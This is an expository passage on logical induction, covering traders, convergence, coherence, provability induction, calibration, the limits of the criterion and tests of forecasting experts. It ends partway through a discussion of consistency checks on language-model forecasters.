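The same calculation limits how much each trader can win. If trader number 10 never risks losing as much as $5, its copy with a $5 budget has weight 2⁻¹⁵, or 1/32,768. The firm's holdings are worth less than $1, so the trader's holdings are worth less than 3 × $32,768, or $98,304. The limit is far higher for traders further down the list.

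The search for prices does not use the deductive process. It limits the firm's gain in every world, including those that the published proofs have ruled out. Proofs affect the prices only through the budgets. Once the process publishes "1 + 1 = 2", a trader who buys the sentence cannot lose on it in any plausible world, so the budgets no longer restrict such purchases. Traders who keep selling it below $1 run out of money. Buyers eventually outweigh sellers, and the price has to rise.

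The inductor learns facts such as 1 + 1 = 2 indirectly. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that how their inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. Its exhaustive search also makes it far too slow to use. The construction proves that a computable reasoner can meet the criterion, but it is not a model of how anyone should think.

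### Comparison with the Dutch book standard

The logical induction criterion is weaker in two ways, and stronger in two others, than the demand that nobody can make a Dutch book against the reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe it as a weakening of that demand.

The logical induction criterion is weaker because it considers only efficiently computable traders and counts only unlimited profits. Each restriction lets the reasoner pass despite a different kind of ignorance. A trader's program can contain the answer to any single question, so a trader that knows the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7 may well be efficiently computable. It can profit while the price is 10 cents, but the reasoner still passes as long as the trader's total profit stays finite. No program can contain the answers to infinitely many unrelated questions, however. Suppose the market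 takes bets on digit number 10ⁿ on day *n*. To know each digit, a trader would have to compute it, and all known methods take far more than polynomial time. The reasoner can therefore pass without knowing these digits, provided that no polynomial-time method exists.

The reasoner's prices may also be incoherent on any particular day, because it fails the criterion only if an efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits from such mistakes. For example, it may price both A and not-A at 60 cents on a thousand days and still meet the criterion.

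One reason the criterion is stronger is that it applies to prices over time, while the Dutch book theorem applies to a single set of prices. If a reasoner's price for A swings forever between 40 and 60 cents, and its prices for A and not-A always add up to a dollar, it can be coherent every day. But it loses 20 cents each time a trader buys A at 40 cents and sells it back at 60.

The second difference is that the trader's gains need not be certain at the outset. The criterion therefore rules out the forecaster who kept pricing heads at one cent on a two-headed coin, which a Dutch book argument could not do. If a process publishes the result of each toss, a trader who buys a share in heads every time exploits the forecaster. Such results can be published because the sentences do not have to be mathematical. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest, for example, that sentences could describe the pixels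 of a webcam image.

A trader can exploit a market without its gains ever becoming certain. Suppose the price of a sentence falls towards zero even though the deductive process never refutes it. A trader buys one share when the price first falls to 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total. After a hundred purchases it holds a hundred shares, which are worth $100 in any plausible world where the sentence is true. Even if the sentence is never proven, the plausible value of the trader's holdings is bounded below but not above, so the trader exploits the market.

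A milder definition of exploitability could require the lowest plausible value to grow without limit, not just the highest. The reasoners who misprice "1 + 1 = 2", "A or B" and the two-headed coin would still count as exploitable. The reasoner just described would not, even though its price for the sentence falls to zero without any proof that the sentence is false.

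## What does an unexploitable reasoner come to know?

If a lasting pattern would let some efficiently computable trader profit without limit, a logical inductor's prices must eventually reflect that pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues derive a long list of theorems from this. Some guarantee that the reasoner is right about particular sentences, others only that it is right on average or that its prices are consistent with one another. Some apply only to the prices the reasoner would reach given unlimited time, while others apply long before anyone could prove the sentence in question.

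### From a flaw in the prices to a trader

Each proof describes an efficiently computable trader that would exploit the prices if they had a certain flaw. No such trader exploits a logical inductor, so its prices cannot have that flaw.

The simplest case is convergence, the theorem that the price of every sentence approaches a limit. Suppose the price of some sentence A does not. Then for some price *p* and some margin ε, A's price both falls below *p* − ε and rises above *p* + ε infinitely often. For example, if *p* is 0.50 and ε is 0.10, the price keeps falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60.

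The trader who buys one share at 40 cents and sells it at 60 profits from such swings, but its orders jump at those prices, and the criterion allows only orders that vary continuously. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore phase them in. Let *H* be the fraction of a share the trader already holds. Each day it buys

(1 − *H*) × *b* − *H* × *s*

shares, where a negative number means selling. The factor *b* is 0 at prices above 45 cents and rises steadily to 1 as the price falls to 40. The factor *s* is 0 below 55 cents and rises to 1 as the price climbs to 60. The trader never holds more than one share or less than none.

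| Day | Price | Trade | Shares held | Total cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.43 | Buys 0.4 | 0.4 | −$0.172 |
| 2 | $0.38 | Buys 0.6 | 1 | −$0.400 |
| 3 | $0.57 | Sells 0.4 | 0.6 | −$0.172 |
| 4 | $0.62 | Sells 0.6 | 0 | $0.200 |

In general, the trader buys only at *p* − ε/2 or less and sells only at *p* + ε/2 or more. On each share it buys or sells, it therefore does at least ε/2 better than if it had traded at *p*. If *V* is the number of shares it has bought and sold so far, its cash is at least

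(ε/2) × *V* − *p* × *H*.

Because *H* is at most 1, this is never below −*p*. The price keeps swinging, so the trader keeps going from no shares to a full share and back, and *V* grows without limit. Its shares never have negative value, so its total value also grows without limit in every plausible world. The trader's order for day *n* repeats the same short rule *n* times, so a program can write it out quickly. The trader therefore exploits the market, so the price in an unexploitable market must converge.

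This proof holds whether or not A is true, and whether or not anyone ever proves it, because the trader gains in either case. Convergence guarantees only that the reasoner's confidence in A settles toward a fixed value.

### Prices in the limit

The limit prices are also coherent. In 1964 Haim Gaifman showed that prices are coherent exactly when every provable sentence has price 1, every refutable sentence has price 0, and the price of "A or B" is the sum of the prices of A and B whenever A and B provably cannot both be true.

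If the limit prices broke one of these conditions, a trader could profit by repeating the same small trade every day. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and their prices approach 0.30 each while the price of "A or B" approaches 0.50. Once the deductive process has ruled out "A and B" and the prices have nearly settled, the trader can make the bookmaker's trade every day and gain about 10 cents each time in every plausible world. The trader doesn't have to work out when to start, because the proof requires only that some efficiently computable trader would succeed, and the right starting day can be written into that trader's program.

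The limit prices therefore match the truth for sentences that the process proves or refutes. For other sentences, the prices only have to be consistent with each other. For instance, if A implies B, A's limit price cannot be higher than B's, even if the process never settles either sentence. Together, the limit prices define a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of deciding every open sentence.

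Matching the truth in the limit is easy for provable sentences. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a program could price every sentence at 0 and change the price to 1 whenever it found a proof. But such a program would never raise a sentence's price before finding a proof.

### Before the proof arrives

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that a program that acts only on proofs can distinguish only whether it has found a proof within its time budget. The survey describes logical induction as an answer to this problem. A logical inductor can assign a sentence a probability near 1 long before a proof is found.

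Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms do not prove this for all inputs at once. Let sentence *n* be "on input *n*, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each sentence can be proved by running the program on that input and recording the result. Suppose the proof of sentence *n* appears on day 10ⁿ. Writing the sentence down takes hardly any time, however long the program runs.

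Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can list a sequence of provable sentences, the price of sentence *n* on day *n* tends to 1 as *n* grows. If the sentences are refutable instead, the price tends to 0. They call this result provability induction. In the example, for large enough *n*, the reasoner is nearly sure of sentence *n* by day *n*, about 10ⁿ days before the proof.

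If the prices on day *n* kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share of an underpriced sentence, wait for the proof, collect $1, then look for another. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never have more than 95 cents at risk. The waits might become extremely long, but the definition of exploitation sets no deadline for a profit. Checking whether a bet has settled may also take too long for an efficient trader, so the trader limits the number of steps in each check and raises that limit from day to day. It may detect a proof late, but it never treats an open bet as settled.

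Garrabrant and colleagues compare a logical inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them. A logical inductor can also learn to separate true sentences from false ones if some efficient rule does so. For example, "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even" is true exactly when the number of ones is even, so the inductor's prices come to follow that rule.

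The reasoner can also learn sentences before the day that matches their number. An efficient program can also list the even-numbered sentences, so the reasoner learns to be nearly sure of sentence 2*n* on day *n*, and likewise of sentence *n*². It also can't keep putting off what it will learn. If every sufficiently late sentence in an efficiently listed sequence reaches a price of at least 0.90 at some point on or after its own day, then the prices on the sentences' own days must eventually be at least about 0.90 too.

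The same theorem applies to questions about whether programs halt. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish. But if an efficient program lists only programs that finish, the reasoner learns to expect the *n*th one to finish, even if that takes longer than the age of the universe. The reasoner also learns to trust that Peano arithmetic has no contradictions up to any finite proof length. Suppose sentence *n* states that no proof of a contradiction from the axioms of Peano arithmetic has fewer than 10 to the power 10ⁿ symbols. If the axioms are consistent, checking all the shorter proofs would establish each such sentence, so the price of sentence *n* on day *n* tends to 1.

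### Relations between sentences

The reasoner may be nearly sure that the slow program's output is 0, 1 or 2 without knowing which. For each input *n*, exactly one of the sentences "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true. As *n* grows, the sum of their prices on day *n* approaches 1, although running the program may take far longer than *n* days.

If the prices were 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20, a trader could sell one share of each and gain 10 cents without predicting the output, just as with the odd and even digits. It again limits its risk by waiting for one set of bets to settle before placing another.

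Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to any linear relation that holds in every world consistent with the axioms, provided that an efficient program can write out the relations and the coefficients stay bounded. For example, if an error in a helper program always makes the main program output 0, then the price of "the output is 0" eventually becomes at least about as high as the price of "the helper reports an error". In another example, exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which. The sum of the seven prices approaches 3, and it stays close to 3 even if a new argument raises some prices and lowers others.

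These theorems are only about whether the prices are consistent with one another. Prices of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 add up to 1 even if the output is 2.

### Frequencies

Even if the reasoner can't efficiently predict which sentences in a sequence are true, it can learn how often they are true. Garrabrant and colleagues, for example, use the digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In its usual version, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth has too many digits for anyone to write down. Let sentence *n* be "the digit at the *n*th of these positions is a 7".

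The theorem applies to sequences of sentences that look random to an efficient observer. To test a sequence, an efficient program gives each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, which may depend continuously on the prices so far. The weights must have an infinite sum so that the test never runs out of sentences. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency *p* if the weighted share of true sentences tends to *p* under every such weighting. No efficient method can then pick out a group of sentences that are true more often than the rest.

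Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a pseudorandom sequence of this kind, the price of sentence *n* on day *n* tends to *p*. If the digits of pi at these positions are pseudorandom, which nobody has proved, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 0.10. Once the process settles an individual digit, the price of the sentence about that digit goes to 0 or 1.

The proof again describes a trader. Suppose the true frequency is 0.10 but the price on day *n* keeps falling below 6 cents. The trader buys only at prices below 8 cents and never holds more than one unsettled share in total. The amounts it buys are one of the weightings in the definition, so about one tenth of the shares it buys must pay. After enough purchases, at least 9 in every 100 shares have paid or will pay. The trader therefore gains at least 1 cent per share on average, less at most $1 for unsettled shares. Since it keeps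 buying forever, its gains have no limit.

Provability induction is the special case in which *p* is 1. If every sentence in a sequence is provable, the proportion of true sentences is 1 under every weighting. The same trader then buys whenever the price is too far below 1 and makes money on every share.

### Bias

Many sequences are neither uniformly true nor pseudorandom. For these, Garrabrant and colleagues measure the reasoner's bias, using the same weightings as before. After *n* sentences, each of which the axioms either prove or refute, the bias is

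Σ *w*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ.

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of sentence *i*, *p*ᵢ is its price on day *i*, and *t*ᵢ is 1 if the sentence is provable and 0 if it is refutable. A positive result means the reasoner priced the sentences too high on average.

The theorem of recurring unbiasedness states that the bias returns arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, so if the bias converges, it must converge to zero. For example, the weights could pick out sentences priced at about 0.80. If the share of these sentences that are true converges, it must converge to about 80%, so the reasoner is calibrated at that price. If the share never converges, for example because the truth values come in longer and longer runs, the theorem guarantees only that the bias keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero.

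Unbiasedness is a stricter requirement than calibration. Suppose a reasoner assigns probability 0.80 to equal numbers of two kinds of sentences. All sentences of the first kind are true, and 60% of the second kind are. The reasoner is calibrated, because 80% of the sentences are true overall. But if an efficient program can tell the kinds apart, weights that select only the first kind reveal a bias of −0.20, and weights that select only the second reveal one of +0.20. A logical inductor cannot keep making such errors.

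A stronger theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, applies when the tests are far enough apart for an efficient program to find the answer to each tested sentence before the next test. If the weights pick out only the test days, the bias converges to zero, even if the truth values come in runs. Suppose sentence *k* is about digit number 2ᵏ of pi, and finding that digit takes about 4ᵏ steps. If the first test is on day 2, the next can be on day 4², or 16, and the third on day 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion. Defensive forecasters, by contrast, learn each outcome before the next round, so they can test themselves every round.

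### Sentences that nobody settles

If the process never proves or refutes a sentence, the sentence's price must converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this non-dogmatism. The trader who bought another share each time a price halved would exploit a price that fell to 0 without a refutation, and a similar trader who sold shares would exploit a price that rose to 1 without a proof.

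With Peano arithmetic, for example, the reasoner becomes nearly sure that no contradiction will appear within any given range, but it never becomes sure that the axioms are consistent. Gödel showed that the axioms cannot prove their own consistency if they are consistent. The limit price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is therefore below 1, and it is not guaranteed to be high.

Garrabrant and colleagues note that keeping such prices above zero makes it easier to reason about what would follow if a sentence were true. The probability of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, so it is undefined if B's price is 0. On any one day, this ratio can exceed 100%. If "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, for example, the ratio is 1,200%, so they cap it at 100%. Even so, they prove that a logical inductor's conditional prices, calculated this way, form a logical inductor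 for the original axioms with B added.

The limit price of an unsettled sentence is at least *C* × 2⁻ᵏ, where *k* is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence, and *C* is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. Adding ten bits to *k* divides this minimum by 1,024.

Infinite lists of axioms are harder, because a reasoner might think each axiom possible but the whole list impossible. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, has infinitely many axioms. If the reasoner gave each one an independent even chance, the first 20 would all hold with a probability of about one in a million, and the whole list with probability zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with what the process publishes, the limit price of "the first *n* axioms are all true" stays above the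 same positive number for every *n*.

The limit prices can also serve as a predictor of observations. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964, considers every program that might be generating a sequence of zeros and ones and gives shorter programs more weight. The resulting predictor is called the universal semimeasure. It is not computable, but it predicts almost as well as any computable method in the long run. Suppose the sentences *b*₁, *b*₂, *b*₃ and so on stand for successive bits, and the axioms imply nothing about them. If *M*(*x*) is the weight that the universal semimeasure gives to a string of bits *x*, then the limit price of the claim that the sequence begins with *x* is at least

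*C* × *M*(*x*),

again for some positive constant *C*. Measured by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happens, the limit prices can therefore do worse than Solomonoff's predictor by at most log(1/*C*) in total. If *C* were 1/1,000, that would be about 10 bits over a sequence of any length.

The reverse is not true. For any multiple you choose, some string has a limit price greater than that multiple of its weight under the universal semimeasure. The difference comes from sequences that answer every question of arithmetic consistently with Peano's axioms. The limit prices give these sequences a positive total probability, and the universal semimeasure does not. Like the universal semimeasure, the limit prices are not computable, so the reasoner approaches them without ever being able to tell how close it is.

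### Truth, frequency and consistency

In the table, "on day *n*" means that a theorem applies to the price of sentence *n* on day *n*, with an error that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The last column shows what the deductive process must settle in order for the theorem to apply.

| Theorem | What it concerns | When it holds | What must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Consistency over time | In the limit | Nothing |
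| Coherence | Truth for provable and refutable sentences, consistency for the rest | In the limit | The sentence, or its relation to others |
| Provability induction | Truth | On day *n* | Each sentence |
| Linear constraints | Consistency | On day *n* | The relation between the sentences |
| Pseudorandom frequencies | Frequency | On day *n* | Each sentence |
| Recurring unbiasedness | Frequency | For day-*n* prices on average, infinitely often | Each sentence |
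| Unbiasedness from feedback | Frequency | For day-*n* prices on average, in the long run | Each sentence, before the next test |
| Non-dogmatism | Consistency with what remains possible | In the limit | Nothing |
| Dominance over the universal semimeasure | Truth, compared with another predictor | In the limit | Nothing |

The criterion does not refer to truth, so truth can affect the prices only through how the criterion values bets. Once the process publishes a sentence, anyone who sold a share in it for less than $1 has lost money. A trader who keeps betting on sentences that settle can therefore make unlimited gains only by being right often enough to beat the prices. To prevent any efficient trader from doing this, the prices have to match whatever such a trader could find out about the answers. The trader may be able to find out the answer itself, as with the slow program, or only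 how often the answer is yes, as with the digits of pi.

The connection to truth is much weaker where bets do not settle. "The program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input" is true in the example, and the reasoner comes to expect it of each new input. But the axioms do not prove the general claim, and the process never rules out that it is false, so its limit price must be below 1.

"Settled" also means only that the deductive process has published an answer. If it publishes readings from a faulty thermometer as facts about the temperature, the prices will come to match the readings, and a trader who knows the real temperature will lose money by betting on it. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the axioms are consistent. Without this assumption, a market can meet the criterion whatever its prices are. Suppose the process publishes both A and not-A on day 100. No plausible worlds remain from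 that day on, so the definition of exploitation counts only the values of a trader's holdings during the first 99 days. These always have an upper bound, so no trader exploits the market.

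## What can an unexploitable reasoner still get wrong?

A logical inductor can be wrong about any sentence on any given day, because the logical induction criterion limits only what traders can win over infinitely many days. It can also permanently miss patterns that its traders cannot compute, and its prices for sentences that nobody settles can have almost no connection to the truth. In some cases its record looks terrible even though its prices are right.

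### Any finite number of days

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both meet the logical induction criterion or neither does. In their example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after someone changes its day 23 price for every sentence to 0.

To see why, suppose a trader exploited the damaged market. We could rewrite its program to use 0 wherever it would look up a price from day 23. The rewritten trader would then place the same orders in the original market as the first trader placed in the damaged one. Only the cost of the day 23 orders would differ, and only by a fixed sum. The rewritten trader would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible. The theorem also holds when a billion days are damaged.

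The criterion alone is therefore no reason to trust a price on a particular day. Some forecasting methods offer more than a long-run guarantee. For example, Perdomo and Recht's defensive forecasters have a limit on their error after any number of rounds.

The program that Garrabrant and colleagues construct also does better than the criterion requires, though not by a useful amount. Its trading firm never gains as much as $1, so trader number *k* can never be ahead by more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars if it always risks less than *b* dollars. If trader number 100 always risks less than $1 and gains 5 cents each time the reasoner underprices a certain kind of theorem, its winnings are limited to about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars, which allows about 10³² mistakes. The reasoner may learn much sooner, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

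Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how fast a logical inductor could learn. They give no running time for their own program, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and prices. They expect a trade-off between the time a reasoner spends each day and the number of days it needs, but do not work it out. They do prove that no computable function gives, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays close to 1.

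The proof shows that such a function would let us decide whether any given sentence is provable. We would run two searches at once, one for a proof of the sentence and one for a day on which its price is lower than the function allows for a provable sentence. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it is not provable, its limit price is below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds. One of the searches would always give the right answer, but no program can decide provability in a theory that can describe computations.

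This result is less damaging than it sounds, because it also applies to a reasoner who waits for proofs, since no computable function limits how long the shortest proof of a provable sentence can be. It also does not rule out good rates on particular kinds of sentences.

Researchers have such rates for Solomonoff's predictor. If a program of *k* bits generates a sequence, the predictor's probabilities for the correct bits fall short of 1 by a total of at most about 0.69*k* plus a constant. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) proves upper limits for the harder case in which a pattern fixes only some of the bits, for example when every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it. This case is closer to a logical inductor's, since some sentences follow a rule and others do not. But Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, so these rates count observations,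 not computing time.

Garrabrant and colleagues' program has no way to select which question to work on next, which is a further problem for a user who needs an answer soon. They point out that nobody can direct it to a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

### Patterns that no trader can compute

Suppose it takes 2ⁿ steps to find out whether sentence *n* is true, and no faster method can distinguish the answers from fair coin tosses. No efficiently computable trader can profit from a price of 0.50 on each new sentence, so the reasoner may keep setting that price forever. Its Brier score is 0.25 on every sentence, while a reasoner who did the calculations would score 0.

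A logical inductor can be ignorant of something it had time to work out, so lack of time, which seems a fair excuse for a bounded reasoner, doesn't always excuse it. This can happen because the criterion compares the inductor with its traders, not with what it could have done itself, and it needs more computing time than any of them. On day 30, the calculation in the example takes about a billion steps, and the inductor's exhaustive search for prices may well take longer.

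If we admitted traders who run for 2ⁿ steps, the reasoner would have to learn these answers. But it would need even more time to withstand those traders, and it could still be ignorant of other things it had time to compute.

### One fact counted a thousand times

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in which the right price for each one looks badly wrong afterwards. The sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every sentence in a cluster claims that the same digit of pi is even. The digits are again at the Ackermann positions, 3, 7, 61 and so on. In the table, position 1 is the first digit after the decimal point.

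| Cluster | Number of sentences | Digit | Share of all sentences so far that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (odd) | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 6 (even) | 91% |
| 3 | 100 | 5 (odd) | 9% |
| 4 | 1,000 | Unknown | 91% or 1% |

If nobody can predict these digits, 0.50 is the right price for each sentence in the fourth cluster. Yet the reasoner will have given that price to a thousand sentences that are all true or all false. The same thing happens in every later cluster. Each new cluster contains about nine tenths of the sentences so far, so as long as both odd and even digits keep turning up, the share of true sentences never stops swinging from about 10% or less to about 90% or more and back.

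Traders still push the price towards 0.50. Suppose it stayed at 0.40. A trader who bought a share every day would risk $400 on the fourth cluster and $4,000 on the fifth, so its possible losses would be unlimited. But a trader can buy one share per cluster and wait for the digit before buying another. If half the digits are even, it gains 10 cents per cluster on average. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem for tests that are patient in this way, meaning that they put only a limited total weight on the sentences between day *n* and the much later day when the answer to sentence *n* is available. If the share of true sentences tends to 50% under every such test that an efficient trader could use, the price of sentence *n* on day *n* tends to 0.50.

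The reasoner's poor record therefore comes from counting one fact a thousand times. One possible correction is to score the probability of each sentence given the answers to the earlier ones. Garrabrant and colleagues reject this because the first *n* − 1 sentences have 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sets of answers. For sentence 31 that is about a billion, and small errors in so many conditional probabilities would add up to a useless estimate. Besides, people usually want the unconditional probability of a particular sentence.

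This defence also shows how little evidence the reasoner has. By the end of the tenth cluster, it has faced only ten separate questions in more than a billion days. Telling a true frequency of 50% from one of 40% with any confidence would take about a hundred questions, and the hundredth cluster starts after more than 10⁹⁸ days. Computing the digits takes far longer still. The theorem guarantees that the price tends to 0.50, but no observer will ever be able to check whether it has reached that value.

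### Sentences that never settle

If the deductive process neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the theorems require only that its limit price be consistent with other prices and stay a little away from 0 and 1. They allow the price to settle at 0.20 or at 0.80.

An unexploitable reasoner may also misjudge what would follow from a falsehood. Garrabrant and colleagues note that in 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would be true if Fermat's last theorem were false, for instance that certain unusual curves would exist. Now that the theorem is proved, a reasoner's price for its being false should tend to 0. Nothing then guarantees that probabilities conditional on its being false are reasonable, because a bet that pays only if the theorem is false will never cost anyone money.

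Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, try to settle more sentences by replacing proofs with a game. Consider the claim that some number *x* is at least as large as every number *y*. One might let a share pay out according to what is true among the numbers up to *t* on day *t*. But the largest number in any finite range is at least as large as all the others in it, so the claim would look true every day although it is false. In the game, a verifier who defends the claim first names a value for *x*, say 1,000, and a falsifier then names a value for *y*, say 1,001. A simple calculation shows that the falsifier has won. A share in a sentence is the right to play as its verifier, and the winner gets $1. (Players may in fact name several numbers at once.)

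A sentence is constructively true if some program wins as verifier against every program that plays as falsifier. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that in their market the price of every such sentence tends to 1. This would be an improvement over a logical inductor, whose price for Goldbach's conjecture stays below 1 forever if the conjecture is true but unprovable. In the game, no falsifier could name a counterexample to a true Goldbach's conjecture, so the price should tend to 1.

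The proof seems to have a gap, however. The rules let players pass for as long as they like, to give them time to compute their moves. A falsifier with no winning move can therefore pass forever, so the verifier never collects the dollar. Since the test for exploitation in this market counts only a trader's cash, a trader who buys a true but unprovable sentence might never profit. A deadline would force the falsifier to move, but it could also make a player lose while still computing a winning move.

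Even if someone repairs the proof, the result leaves out some easy theorems. Peano arithmetic proves, for example, that for every program there is a number of steps by which it has halted if it ever halts. But to win as verifier, a program would have to name a large enough number of steps for any program the falsifier chose. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so the sentence is not constructively true. It is not constructively false either, because whichever program a falsifier chooses, some verifier has a large enough number written into it. A logical inductor's price for this sentence tends to 1, whereas Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that their result does not cover sentences of this kind.

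They also show that no computable scheme of bets could arrive at the truth about every sentence of arithmetic. Suppose a computable rule assigned each sentence's share a value every day, and these values tended to 1 for every true sentence and to 0 for every false one. We could then define truth within arithmetic as "the values tend to 1", but a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski rules out any such definition.

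One of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's three criticisms of logical induction itself is that it ignores how a general claim relates to its instances. The criticism is partly unfair, because the deductive process outputs that "5 has the property" implies "some number has the property", and the prices come to reflect this implication. But the price of "some number has the property" can stay above the prices of all its instances. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the limit price of "there is a contradiction of at most *n* symbols" is 0 for every *n*, yet the limit price of "there is a contradiction" is above 0.

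Another criticism is that logical induction assumes a set of axioms and cannot justify believing them. The critics would like a reasoner to trust a formal theory because traders who use it make money. The criticism seems right, since a logical inductor treats whatever its deductive process outputs as settled.

They also argue that logical induction cannot easily be extended beyond formal logic. They grant that it does something like learning from experience about sentences the axioms leave open, but object that this learning also fails to account for the link between general claims and their instances.

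### Passing a test without knowing anything

A reasoner's good forecasting record need not show knowledge, as the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003. Suppose a test passes or fails an expert based only on the forecasts and outcomes in a finite number of rounds, and an expert who reports the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing about the events can also pass with a probability of at least about 95%, whatever happens. This person must know the test in advance and choose forecasts at random, and the outcomes must not depend on the random choices.

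The proof treats the test as a game between the expert and an opponent who chooses the outcomes. If the opponent had to reveal its probabilities first, the expert could simply report them and pass 95% of the time. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, it makes no difference in a finite game of this kind which side reveals its random strategy first. So the expert has a random strategy that passes 95% of the time against every sequence of outcomes. (Rounding the forecasts makes the game finite.)

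In 2008 Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests with no time limit, in which the expert hands over a complete theory at the start. An ignorant expert can still pass if the verdict in any round depends only on the outcomes so far and on what the theory predicted up to then. A year later, they constructed a test that an ignorant expert cannot reliably pass. Such a test has to use what the theory predicts for later rounds. Traders who bet against a reasoner cannot run such a test, because they see only its past and present prices.

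None of these results limits the expert's computing time. A test with 100 rounds has about 10³⁰ possible sequences of outcomes, too many to solve the game directly. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra showed in 2009 that the difficulty can be unavoidable. Their test runs quickly and passes an expert who knows the true probabilities, but an ignorant expert can pass it reliably only by solving hard computational problems.

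A test based on factoring shows how this is possible. The first outcomes spell out, in binary, a large number that is the product of two primes. The next outcomes may or may not spell out the smaller prime. An expert fails only if the prime appears and the expert had given it a probability below 1/1,000. An expert who reports the true probabilities therefore fails with a probability below 1/1,000. An ignorant expert has to pass whatever the outcomes are, including when the prime appears, and so must usually give the prime a probability of at least 1/1,000. Anyone could then factor the number by showing it to this expert and drawing digits at random according to the forecasts. After a few thousand attempts, one of the strings would very probably be the prime. Nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, so nobody knows how an ignorant expert could pass this test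 quickly.

Whether passing shows knowledge therefore depends on whether the reasoner or its tester has more computing power. Someone who quickly passes the factoring test probably knows something about how the numbers arose, or has discovered a remarkable algorithm. A logical inductor, by contrast, can run all the traders that test it and set its prices accordingly, so its passing on any finite record shows little except that it has more computing power than they do.

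Passing every efficient test forever is a much stronger condition. To meet it, the reasoner must learn any pattern in settled sentences that an efficient trader could use to make unlimited profits. An observer with no more computing power than the traders could not find a lasting fault in the reasoner's prices, so for that observer, knowing those patterns may mean little more than having such prices.

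Even for a bounded reasoner, knowledge can mean more than passing these tests. A reasoner who gives each remote digit of pi a 0.10 probability of being a 7 can pass them all, and so can one who somehow knows the digits. In 2008 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that a simple test can tell an informed expert from an uninformed one by comparing their forecasts, even though no test of the same kind works on one expert alone. Suppose exactly one of the next ten digits is a 7. The reasoner who knows the digits gave the observed sequence of 7s and non-7s a probability of 1, while the other gave it 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.04. After ten digits, the evidence favours the reasoner who knows them by about 26 to 1.

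## Do forecasters who are harder to exploit predict better?

Forecasters whose predictions are logically consistent tend to predict better, but correcting inconsistencies improves accuracy only a little and can reduce it. The evidence comes from language models, human judges and prediction markets. The studies test for simple arbitrage, a guaranteed profit from a few related forecasts. This is a far weaker test than the logical induction criterion, under which a forecaster must also withstand traders who learn from outcomes.

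### Measuring inconsistency by profit

A language model usually answers each forecasting question separately, so its answers to related questions may be inconsistent. Anyone can check consistency as soon as the model answers, but checking accuracy means waiting for the outcomes. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed such consistency checks in 2023. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues developed a measure of inconsistency based on arbitrage.

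They treat the forecasts as the opening prices of an automated market maker, a program that trades with anyone and moves its prices with each order. A trader who moves the price of a claim from *p* to *q* gains ln(*q*/*p*) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) dollars if it is false. They measure inconsistency as the largest profit a trader can guarantee.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to both A and not-A, and the trader moves both prices to 0.50. If A is true, the trader loses 18.2 cents on A and gains 22.3 cents on not-A. If A is false, the two amounts switch, so the trader makes 4.1 cents either way. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 would give the trader 1 cent, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is 0.10 away from 1, but they give the trader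 5.7 cents.

### Consistency and accuracy in language models

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, with ten kinds of consistency check. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all of which resolved between May and August 2024. The table shows the correlation between the arbitrage measure and the Brier score. A positive number means less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

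| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| A and not-A add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
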